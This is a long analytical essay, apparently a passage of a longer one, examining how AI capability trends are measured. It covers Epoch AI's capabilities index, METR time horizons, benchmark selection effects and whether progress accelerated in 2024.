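GPT-3's score of 1.01 is the weak point in that comparison. It relies on sparse early data, and it is for text-davinci-001, a later version tuned to follow instructions, so the original GPT-3 may have been weaker. If GPT-3's true score were 0.63, the two steps would be equal.

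Judging by time horizons, the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 appear nearly equal. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Ho and colleagues' conversion puts those steps at 0.97 and 0.87 units. The evidence is too limited to say which step was larger, but neither measure shows a plateau.

Older benchmarks could easily have made steady progress look like a plateau. Most tests on which GPT-3 had scored well enough to be informative were nearly saturated before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a programming test. Epoch therefore measured each step between models on tests that were prominent at the time and hard for the older model. It counted gains in percentage points but conceded that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to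 55%. On a logistic curve, the first gain requires 3.7 times as large an increase in capability.

Frequent releases also made GPT-5's improvement feel small. GPT-5 scores 2.5 ECI points above o3-pro, which had come out 58 days earlier. At 14 points a year, the expected gain over that period is 2.2 points, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend. The name "GPT-5" suggested about two years of progress, but people who had been using the latest models saw only two months of it.

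### GPT-4's year at the top

The ECI contains one long flat stretch that saturation can't explain. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. In Epoch AI's analysis, o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks.

Epoch calculates these scores retrospectively, using tests that were far from saturated at GPT-4's level. GPT-4 solved 1% of Mock AIME, for example, so a much stronger model from 2023 would have stood out. The end of the flat stretch is uncertain because Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5 and GPT-4 scores 126.2, with intervals several points wide. If Epoch required a clear margin, GPT-4 would stay in the lead for longer.

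The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 was an outlier when it launched, or that competition has become much fiercer since. The ECI data fit both readings. GPT-4 started about 3 points above the line that Epoch later fitted through the record-setting non-reasoning models, or half a year of progress at that line's slope. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, scored no higher on the index.

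Other developers were improving quickly in the meantime. Anthropic's score rose from 119.5 with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus less than eight months later. A frontier trend leaves out this kind of progress. In February 2024, an analyst would have seen almost no gain at the frontier over the previous year. By the end of December 2024, the record had risen by 16 points.

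## How much does the trend depend on which benchmarks are included?

Benchmarks saturate, so measuring a long trend requires choosing new ones to add. The chosen tests may happen to show faster or slower progress than others would have. They may also favor certain skills, such as mathematics or coding. Designers also write new tests with current models in mind, which can distort the scale itself.

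### Dropping benchmarks at random

Ho and colleagues measured the effect of chance by repeating their fit 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median rate of progress at the frontier was 0.54 capability units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full collection, and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Under the paper's conversion, the time horizon doubles every 5.2 months at the lower rate and every 3.5 months at the higher one.

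Chance in which benchmarks are included therefore affects the estimated rate about as much as the ordinary statistical uncertainty in the full fit. The conclusion that the frontier is advancing still holds, but one analyst's rate could be almost 50% higher than another's. The paper doesn't give the share of benchmarks it dropped, which matters because removing two or three out of 38 would barely change any fit.

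Random removal also can't reveal a bias that the benchmarks share. Suppose 30 of the 38 tested maths or coding and the other 8 tested other skills. A random half would contain 19 benchmarks, of which about 15, and always at least 11, would test maths or coding, because only 8 test anything else. All 100 trends would mainly describe maths and coding, and their close agreement would be no evidence about other skills. Similarly, if every benchmark exaggerated progress by 20%, every subset would too.

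### Splitting one benchmark into two

A skill's weight in an index also depends on how finely publishers divide their tests. Suppose a model takes a coding test and a maths test, both with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2 on the scale of the five-model example. It scores 88% in coding, which implies a capability of 4, and 50% in maths, which implies 3. A least-squares fit with a single capability number must predict the same score on both tests. Its best prediction is the mean, 69%, which gives a capability of 3.40.

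Now the publisher divides the coding test into two equally difficult halves, and the model scores 88% on each. The best single prediction becomes the mean of 88, 88 and 50, which is 75%. The capability rises to 3.56, an increase equivalent to two months' progress, even though the model has given the same answers to the same questions.

Real collections contain milder cases of duplication. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks for the ECI, compared with 41 in Epoch's overview. FrontierMath counts as two benchmarks (Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4). ARC-AGI and OSWorld, a test of computer use, also count as two each because the list includes an original and a newer version. The benchmarks in each pair differ in difficulty, so they aren't pure duplicates, but each pair still counts one type of task twice. The list also includes METR's time horizons, so the ECI and the time horizon aren't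 fully independent measures of progress.

### Benchmarks that developers advertise

Developers can train their models for particular tests, or publish only favorable results. If either practice were common, models should look more capable on the benchmarks developers advertise than on others. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing 9 advertised benchmarks with 10 unadvertised ones. They counted a benchmark as advertised if at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because unadvertised ones tend to be newer and harder.

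Models' estimated capabilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. To see whether chance could explain this gap, the researchers repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two random groups. The gap was not statistically significant. The p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large) averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark anchored the scale.

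But with only 19 benchmarks, the test would probably miss a moderate effect. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. The true gap could then be as large as 0.3 or 0.4 units, or seven to nine months of progress. The result is good evidence against inflation of a year or more, but not against inflation of six months.

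A constant gap would raise the whole curve without changing its slope. If the gap had grown from zero to 0.12 units over two years, it would have added 0.06 units a year to a trend based on the advertised benchmarks, or about 11% of the measured rate. If it had grown to 0.35 units, it would have added about a third. The comparison pools models from different dates, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

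The definition of "advertised" is also crude. A developer may train for a test without reporting a score, or report a score on a test it made no special effort to do well on. Either would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any real effect.

### Which scores reach the table

Selective reporting matters most where developers are the only source of scores. The ECI takes 14 of its 59 benchmarks from developers' own reports, and 13 of those date from 2022 or earlier. The early part of the trend therefore depends more on developers' choices than the recent part does. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results. To counter this, Epoch adds its own test runs and independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not the model does well.

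An IRT fit corrects for some kinds of inflation. If every developer exaggerated its MMLU score equally, the fit would treat MMLU as an easier test. The fit can't correct for unpublished bad results, because it uses only published scores. Suppose a model takes eight tests, and the capability estimates from these tests vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 ECI points. If the developer publishes only the best four results, their average is about 3.6 points too high, or three months of recent progress. If developers did this more often in the early years, the long-run trend would look slower than it was.

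When a model has several scores on the same benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI also uses only the highest in the ECI. The stated aim is to capture the upper end of what each model can do. This is reasonable, but a model with more test runs has more chances of a high score by luck. The best of four runs with the same expected score is on average about one standard deviation above it. If the standard deviation is 3 percentage points near the middle of the range, that adds 0.6 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 1.5 on one as shallow as WeirdML.

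Luck of this size is small compared with both the 14 points of progress a year and the effect of the high-effort settings that only recent models offer.

### Why one number works at all

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why an index with a single number per model can be useful. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they share and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was fairly strong even between benchmarks in different categories, with a median of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests.

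Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2 would do worse than Claude Opus 4.5 on practically any test, so including both raises every correlation. Suppose that coding and maths skills both rise by 14 points a year, and that each model deviates independently from the trend in each skill, typically by 5 points. The correlation between the two skills is then 0.91 among models released evenly over four years, but only 0.14 among models released within six months of each other.

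Benchmarks can therefore be highly correlated across many years and still differ widely on which current model is best. A high correlation is better support for a long-run trend, because it shows that scores on nearly all benchmarks move in the same direction over time. But it isn't evidence that they rise at the same speed. In the example, the correlation would be even higher if one skill rose 14 points a year and the other 28.

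The strength of the agreement also depends on which tests people write. Lewis points out that designers of IQ tests avoid tasks that depend heavily on specialised knowledge or a particular language, which makes human ability look more uniform. A single number would summarise AI models' performance less well on human IQ tests than on the usual benchmarks.

### "Claudiness" and other dimensions

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI to find out what a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains.

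The first component essentially measures general capability. It gave every major benchmark a positive weight of similar size, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, and explained about half of the variation. The second component gave positive weights to agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so it was named "Claudiness". GPT-5 scored lowest.

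The evidence for this second component is weak, because it was only borderline significant compared with random data of the same shape, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from similar cases before running the analysis. But the component fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. Claude's gap between maths and general performance may have been shrinking by May 2026. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within 1 point of their general ECI on maths, whereas earlier Claude models had larger gaps. A trend based only on maths would therefore show faster recent progress at Anthropic than the general index does.

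Epoch AI considers two explanations for the strong first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and benchmarks rise together because developers work on all of them. Both worlds would produce similar scores. The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though that training might still generalise well.

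The choice of benchmarks matters much less in the deep world, where any broad collection would show about the same trend. In the contingent world, a trend partly measures where developers have put their effort, and a collection weighted towards the same areas overstates general progress. One reason to expect this overlap is that benchmarks are easiest to run when a program can check the answers, and Epoch AI notes that the same property makes maths and programming natural targets for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatic rewards.

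### Measuring several abilities

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, but they can't show whether coding, for example, has improved faster than maths over several years, because Epoch scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. They can show that one developer's models are unusually good at coding, or that one release made a sudden jump.

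A four-axis Bayesian version of the ECI, from late summer 2026, gives each model separate scores for fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It compares models with groups of people on each axis, and the best models pass these groups at different times depending on the axis. On scientific knowledge, the best models had probably passed every human group. On agentic tasks, they were just reaching the level of skilled generalists and were projected to pass committees of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they were already at about the level of skilled generalists but were not projected to pass the top human performers until mid-2028.

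These dates are not robust. Scores fill only 6% of the table, so the fit needed extra assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs reached a different solution that moved the dates by months or years. The eight benchmarks that most clearly define the fourth axis also have no results for models later than mid-2024, so recent models' positions on that axis come from the assumptions.

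*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used much denser data, with answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It compared six possible structures for the abilities behind the leaderboard's six benchmarks. The structure with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted held-out answers best, with an average error of 0.21. A general ability alone did only slightly worse, with 0.23. Answers to some questions were also more alike than any of these structures could explain, so the questions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

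The study also measured how reliably scores rise with model size. It gives the slope for raw scores a reliability of 0.53, where

reliability = (average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of the slope across contexts)

The contexts are the benchmarks, model designs, contributors and types of deployment. A reliability of 0.53 means that the slope varies between contexts with a standard deviation 94% as large as the average slope. An analyst looking at one context could easily find growth twice as fast as average, or almost none. For the general ability, the reliability was 0.97. This is good evidence for estimating a general factor before measuring a trend. However, the slope measures change with model size, not over time, and many of the models are variants of the same few originals.

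### Adding coding tests

A small change to the five-model example shows how a tilt towards one skill can steepen a trend. Suppose each model has separate maths and coding skills, and both rise by one unit a year up to Model C. Developers then concentrate on coding, which starts to rise by two units a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, the index here is the average of the capabilities that the individual tests imply.

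| Year | Model | Maths | Coding | Index from 3 maths tests | Index from 3 maths tests and 1 coding test | Index from 3 maths tests and 3 coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | D | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| 4 | E | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

If the index includes only maths tests, progress is steady. If it includes one coding test, progress accelerates by 25% after Model C, and with three coding tests it accelerates by 50%, even though the models are the same. The three indices differ because they give coding different weights. None contains an error, so choosing between them requires deciding how much coding matters.

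The added tests can also change which models count as the frontier. Suppose a coding specialist is released halfway between Models D and E, with a maths skill of 2 and a coding skill of 5.5. With one coding test, its index is 2.9, below Model D's 3.25. With three, it is 3.75, a new record.

The ECI would correct for some kinds of tilt, because it estimates a slope for each benchmark. If coding had risen twice as fast as maths from the start, the fit could give the coding tests slopes twice as steep, and the trend would not change. The fit can't do this when the relationship between the skills changes partway, as it does at Model C. Lewis describes a version of this problem where the mix of skills differs between easy and hard tests. If most of the hard tests are about coding, a model that is especially good at coding will rise above the earlier trend partly because "general capability" now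 depends more on coding.

### Tests built around current models

A new benchmark is useful to developers and customers only if it distinguishes between the models they are choosing from. Lewis argues that this need affects how people design tests and which ones they use, even when nobody tries to game the results. Epoch AI likewise suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the top models score poorly on them. If so, new tests would tend to cover the weaknesses of whichever models led when the tests appeared.

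This can distort an IRT scale even if every score is correct. Suppose Model C has a capability of 2 on existing tests but an unusual weakness worth half a unit on a certain type of puzzle. Designers notice the weakness and build a benchmark from such puzzles. For a model without the weakness, the benchmark would have a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2. The distortion then develops as follows:

1. Model C performs on the new benchmark like a model with a capability of 1.5 and scores 5%. A typical model with its overall capability would have scored 12%.
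2. An analyst who knows the slope and takes Model C's capability to be 2 concludes that the benchmark's difficulty is 3.5.
3. Model D has a capability of 3 and no such weakness, perhaps because its developer trained it on similar puzzles. It scores 50%.
4. The analyst therefore gives Model D a capability equal to the estimated difficulty, 3.5.

Progress from C to D looks like 1.5 units when it was 1. Scores from older tests would move the estimate back towards 3, but evaluators often stop running those tests once they saturate. The opposite error would occur if designers always chose puzzles on which current models were unusually strong.

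If every generation of tests exaggerated progress by the same 50%, the ECI would not change, because its scale fixes the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points and rescaling would remove the exaggeration. A false acceleration appears only if designers select more strongly for current models' weaknesses, for example when many benchmarks aimed at those weaknesses are released within a short time. If designers later switched to random samples of ordinary work, progress would seem to slow.

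Designers can also separate similar models by choosing questions of nearly equal difficulty, which makes scores rise more steeply with capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that if a test's 1,000 questions vary widely in difficulty, only a few are at any one level, so the results are noisier. If newer tests were steeper, a plain average of scores would accelerate even if capability improved steadily.

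IRT corrects for steeper slopes only if old and new tests share one shape of curve, an assumption Lewis disputes. Checking it requires many models with results on both kinds of test, but few models have both because each generation is mostly run on the tests of its own time. Running current models on older tests and older models on new ones would make the check stronger. Lewis suspects that a change in the tests, and not only in the models, contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024.

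## Did AI progress speed up in 2024, or did the measurement change?

Several analyses have found that the best AI models began to improve up to twice as fast during 2024. The usual explanation is reasoning models, which first came out that September with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. But around the same time, benchmark designers released many new tests, mostly of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. If these tests stretched the scale used to measure progress, the effect would look the same on a chart as a real acceleration.

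### Estimates of the break

Ho and colleagues developed a method for detecting sudden accelerations and applied it to historical data. The best-fitting break was in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 units a year after it. That is a 1.95-fold increase in the rate, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. Adding models from before 2023 moved the break to mid-2024 and lowered the ratio to about 1.7.

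Epoch AI then ran a similar analysis on the ECI, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible break dates, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The frontier gained 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards. Ho and colleagues' rates are almost the same, at 8.1 and 15.8 when converted at 23 ECI points per unit. The two analyses are hardly independent, because they use the same formula and much of the same data.

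| Analysis | Date of the break | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2023 on | April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, with earlier models | Mid-2024 | – | – | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, ECI | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, METR's time horizons | October 2024 | – | – | 1.4 |
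| METR's own estimate, cited by Ho and colleagues | 2024 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | 1.75 |
| Epoch AI, non-reasoning and reasoning models | September 2024, set in advance | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.2 |

Epoch's estimates have wide 90% intervals, from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio on the ECI and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Epoch also compared the broken line with a single straight line on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The broken line scored 43.6 and the straight line 48.8. That gap of 5.2 favours the break by e^(5.2/2), or 13.5 to 1.

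That figure is probably too high. The fit uses only the 17 models that set a record. The criterion's standard correction for small samples adds 0.9 to the straight line's score and 3.3 to the broken line's, which cuts the odds to about 4 to 1. In resampled versions of the data, the broken line scored better 90% of the time on this criterion and about 80% on a stricter one. A break is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. Epoch didn't compare the broken line with a smooth curve in this analysis, so gradual acceleration could also explain the result.

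### Why the break comes before reasoning models

The estimated break on the ECI comes five months before the release of o1-preview, and even the latest date in its interval is a few weeks before that release. This seems to be evidence against reasoning models having caused the break, but the method may have shifted the date.

Epoch AI's fit requires the lines before and after the break to meet, so if capability jumps suddenly, the steeper line has to start before the jump. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch fitted separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models without requiring them to meet. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other. It is also steeper by 7.8 points a year, so extending it backwards makes the two lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A fit that requires the lines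 to meet would therefore place the break well before September 2024, even if reasoning models caused the whole change.

The date of one record may also have made the break appear earlier. The data for the first analysis list Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132 and a release date in May 2024. The newer data list two versions of the model, one from May that scores 127 and one from September that scores 133. The first analysis therefore seems to have dated a September score to May.

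### The slow year after GPT-4

The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one can be high because progress was fast in the later period or because it was slow in the earlier one. The frontier on the ECI barely moved during GPT-4's long lead, which takes up a large part of the "before" period.

GPT-4 strongly affects the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models is fitted to ten record-setting models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and rises by 6.4 points a year. Without GPT-4, a line fitted to the other nine rises by 10.8 points a year. The line for reasoning models rises by 14.2 points a year, which is 2.2 times as steep as the non-reasoning line with GPT-4 included and 1.3 times as steep without it.

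Starting with Claude 3 Opus isn't obviously fairer, because it leaves out the slow year altogether. But the result shows that models without extended reasoning were also improving quickly from early 2024. Reasoning models can't explain that improvement, which might instead come from competitors catching up with an unusually strong GPT-4 or from a change in the tests.

The classification of models adds some uncertainty too. Epoch treats every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, with seven exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. Some models after GPT-4.5 don't reason at length, but few of them set records, so misclassifying them probably matters little for the frontier.

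The growth of METR's time horizons also slowed after GPT-4. The doubling times below are based on the horizons of the first and last models in each period, from Epoch AI's copy of METR's data.

| Period | First and last model | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to March 2023 | GPT-2 and GPT-4 | 5.7 months |
| March 2023 to October 2024 | GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 7.8 months |
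| October 2024 to November 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) and Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.0 months |

Progress in the last period was nearly twice as fast as in the second, but only 1.4 times as fast as in the first. Part of the 2024 acceleration was therefore a recovery from the slow second period. Doubling times based on two models are crude, but GPT-4 is clearly well above the earlier trend in both measures.

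Data from before 2023 don't establish how slow progress was before the break. Only 6 of the 17 records in Epoch's first analysis predate the break, and 3 of those are from December 2021 and January 2022, with uncertainty intervals 27 to 33 points wide. These three scores make the early trend steeper, so they tend to make the acceleration look smaller. Over the two years from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, the ECI rose by only about 4 points a year. Epoch reports that its conclusions are much the same without the unreliable early scores, but it advises caution with any estimate from before 2023.

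### Record-setters and release schedules

Release schedules also changed around the time of the break. After GPT-4 had led for a year, a new record-setting model typically appeared about every seven weeks. More frequent releases can make progress look faster even if the underlying technology improves at a constant rate.

Suppose the best model inside a company improves steadily by 10 points a year. If the company releases a model once a year, its best public score is up to date on release day and 10 points behind just before the next release, so it is 5 points behind on average. With monthly releases, the average lag is 0.4 points. An analyst who tracks the best public score each day would see about 4.6 extra points of progress around the switch from yearly to monthly releases, equal to almost six months of real improvement.

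More releases also make it more likely that luck will inflate the highest score. If two equally capable models are released in a quarter and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher score will be 1.1 points too high on average. With eight models, the highest will be 2.8 points too high on average. Moving from two releases to eight would therefore add 1.7 points to the record, or about six weeks of progress at the recent rate.

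Both effects raise the curve while the schedule is changing but don't make it permanently steeper. The frontier on the ECI kept rising by 14 points a year until mid-2026, which is hard to attribute to a change of schedule in 2024.

A least-squares fit to record-setters also gives each record equal weight. If a developer splits one upgrade into five small releases, the chart gets five points instead of one, and the fit follows that period more closely. To address this, Epoch's later study repeated the analysis on several versions of the data.

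### Four measures and eight curves

That study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, is the broadest test of the 2024 break so far. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures, two of which it built by fitting an IRT model to results on individual questions.

| Measure | Data | First forecast starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Epoch's collection of benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 added | June 2024 | Acceleration |
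| METR's 50% time horizon | Logarithm of the published horizons | January 2024 | Acceleration |
| Maths index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and results from MathArena | September 2024 | Acceleration |
| WeirdML index | Repeated attempts at the tasks in WeirdML's second version | January 2025 | Steady progress |

For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves:

- **Constant pace:** one straight line.
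- **Sudden change:** two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, or a line that may bend once.
- **Gradual acceleration:** a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

Epoch had already put time horizons on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a straight line means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

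A flexible curve can fit past data well, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. On the ECI, for example, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions were from later results. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the series. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. This method, called expanding-window validation, fits each curve only to data from before the period it forecasts.

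Epoch repeated the comparison with each of its alternatives to counting record-setters and reached the same broad conclusions each time. One alternative draws a straight line from each record to the next, which removes most of the effect of release schedules.

On the three measures that accelerated, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the gradual curves did nearly as well on individual measures. Epoch tested how stable the rankings were by dropping single observations or blocks of data, and did not rule out any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials. It concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

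The three accelerations are weaker evidence than they seem. The measures overlap, since the ECI's current list includes METR's time horizons and most of the benchmarks in the maths index. All three also concentrate on programming and maths, and Epoch warns that other skills may not have sped up as much.

WeirdML, the exception, is also a coding test. Epoch suggests that its rules may explain the difference, because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real break in the trend could easily have gone undetected.

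Epoch is cautious about the cause. Around the same time, developers began using more computing power when models answer questions, expanded reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models reflects all of these changes, so the study can't separate their effects.

### How often the method raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with a known right answer. A typical simulation had 600 models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks that became harder at a constant rate. Progress in the simulation suddenly sped up at the start of 2027. The researchers scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores within set limits, such as 5% to 95%. They then estimated the models' capabilities from these scores and ran the same test as on the real data.

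With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The method was much worse at identifying steady progress. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. If an analyst considers a doubling and steady progress equally likely, and the method always detects a real doubling, then a reported acceleration should raise the analyst's confidence in a doubling from 50% to 72% at the average false-alarm rate. At the highest rate, 54%, it should rise only to 65%.

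Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag periods for further investigation. The historical break fell just short of being flagged, with a ratio of 1.95 against a threshold of 2. More than a year of later data supports the 2024 break, and that is better evidence than a flag after three months.

The simulations also leave out a change in the type of test, which is the possibility that matters most here. The simulated benchmarks become harder at a constant rate, so the false alarms come only from noise. A useful extension would keep progress steady, make new benchmarks steeper from 2024 on, and count how often the method reports a break.

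### What shape METR's trend has

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with a Bayesian IRT model. Unlike METR's method, which treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, the reanalysis lets their difficulty vary. It also jointly estimates the AI models' abilities and the trend in those abilities over time.

It compares four shapes for that trend on a logarithmic scale of hours: a straight line, which means exponential growth; a quadratic and a power law, which can both grow faster than exponentially; and an S-curve, which levels off. All four fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differ by at most about 6 points, and their predicted probabilities are almost equally accurate. But their forecasts are very different. It also tests a fifth curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data did not move the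 estimated date from where the prior assumptions had put it.

This result concerns the period after the break more than the break itself, because the main analysis uses METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data, which begin at roughly the point where the trend bends. In reply, METR staff pointed out that older results go back to GPT-2 and that some of the curves would probably fit them badly. A second version with all the data still couldn't distinguish between the curve shapes, though it showed a visible bend that smooth curves didn't fit well. It didn't test a line with a break, because the calculations take a long time, so we don't know whether one would fit better than a smooth curve.

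The reanalysis and Epoch's April study therefore mostly agree. Horizons have grown faster since 2024 than in the years just before, but the data can't show whether they are now growing at a new constant rate, still accelerating or starting to slow.

The reanalysis also argues that METR's horizons at 80% reliability are about ten times too long. METR staff dispute this. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, used a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. An error of that kind would shift the whole curve up or down without creating or removing a break in the trend.

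### The case that the tests changed

The measurement explanation is that capability rose at a more constant rate than the charts suggest, and the new tests made later gains look larger. The evidence for this is that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have fitted slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier benchmarks, so their scores rise more for the same gain in capability.

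IRT corrects for steeper slopes, but the correction may be too small. The fit penalises extreme values, which pulls steep slopes down, and without the penalty the new benchmarks are about twice as steep as the old ones. If the true slope ratio is 2 and the fit uses 1.5, the fit overstates capability gains on the new benchmarks by a third. Ho and colleagues' acceleration ratio of 1.95 would then shrink to about 1.5. Steeper slopes would explain the whole acceleration only if the new benchmarks were about three times as steep as the old ones, which is more than either estimate.

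This calculation assumes that all benchmarks share one S-shaped curve. It also does not account for the new tests focusing more on the skills that reasoning models are best at, which could make the index rise even more steeply.

METR's suite similarly combines single-step SWAA tasks with longer HCAST tasks, which require many steps in a row. Suppose a model fails 4% of individual steps and a new model fails 2%. On single-step tasks, success rises from 96% to 98%. On tasks with 30 steps that must all go right, it rises from 29% to 55%. HCAST results would respond more strongly to the same improvement, so steady progress would seem to speed up as models moved from SWAA to HCAST tasks. In METR's original paper, the trend was steeper for HCAST tasks alone than for the whole suite, which gives this explanation some support.

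If both measures show acceleration where harder tests replace easier ones, their agreement about 2024 is not independent confirmation. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope and no such transition, shows no acceleration, which also fits this explanation. In the maths index, the only benchmark from before 2024 is 30–40% less steep than the others, and the acceleration may be smaller than in the ECI.

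The timing counts against the argument about METR's suite. GPT-4 already had a horizon of more than five minutes in March 2023, so the frontier had largely moved beyond the SWAA tasks a year and a half before the October 2024 break that Epoch found. Horizons also grew faster while models were crossing the short tasks, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, than in the year and a half that followed. If a seam between the two sets of tasks had caused the break, growth should have been slower during the short tasks and faster afterward. The share of tasks that models complete does rise faster once it passes about a quarter, roughly where the SWAA tasks end, but that alone can't explain a change in late 2024.

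### How to separate the two explanations

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, other models should have kept improving at their old pace. If the new tests caused it, all models should seem to improve faster once those tests dominate the index. Non-reasoning models gained 11 points in a year, after gaining almost nothing the year before. This fits a change in the tests better, though catching up with GPT-4 could also explain the gain.

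Reasoning models score higher than other models released around the same time. The reasoning model o1 scores 5 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4.5, which came out two months later. Because both scores are on the same scale, stretching the scale could exaggerate this gap but not create it. If the index gives too much weight to reasoning tasks, o1's lead on it could be larger than its lead in general ability.

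Both explanations predict the WeirdML result, so it doesn't help to choose between them. Three further analyses would help, but none of the studies of the break reports them in full.

**Running older models on newer benchmarks** would measure the slopes of the new tests over a wider range of capability and strengthen the links between the two periods. If the tests caused the apparent speed-up, the ratio of the slopes should fall towards 1 as these results are added to the fit. But older models score close to zero on most new tests. A model at GPT-4's level would score about 2% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI.

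A fixed basket of tests would measure every model with the same questions, so the trend could not be affected by how different benchmarks were joined. The tests would have to be informative over the whole period, which rules out most benchmarks. WeirdML comes close because it has a shallow slope. By the ECI formula, scores on it go from 10% at an ECI of 118, about GPT-3.5's level, to 90% at 173, about the level of the best models in November 2026. Running more models from 2022 and 2023 on WeirdML would be a cheap and useful test, although its unusual rules would still limit the conclusions.

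An analyst could build the index only from old and new benchmarks with about the same slope. A real acceleration should still appear in that index. Forcing a single slope on all the existing benchmarks would not work, because it would understate the slopes of the steep new tests and exaggerate recent progress even more.

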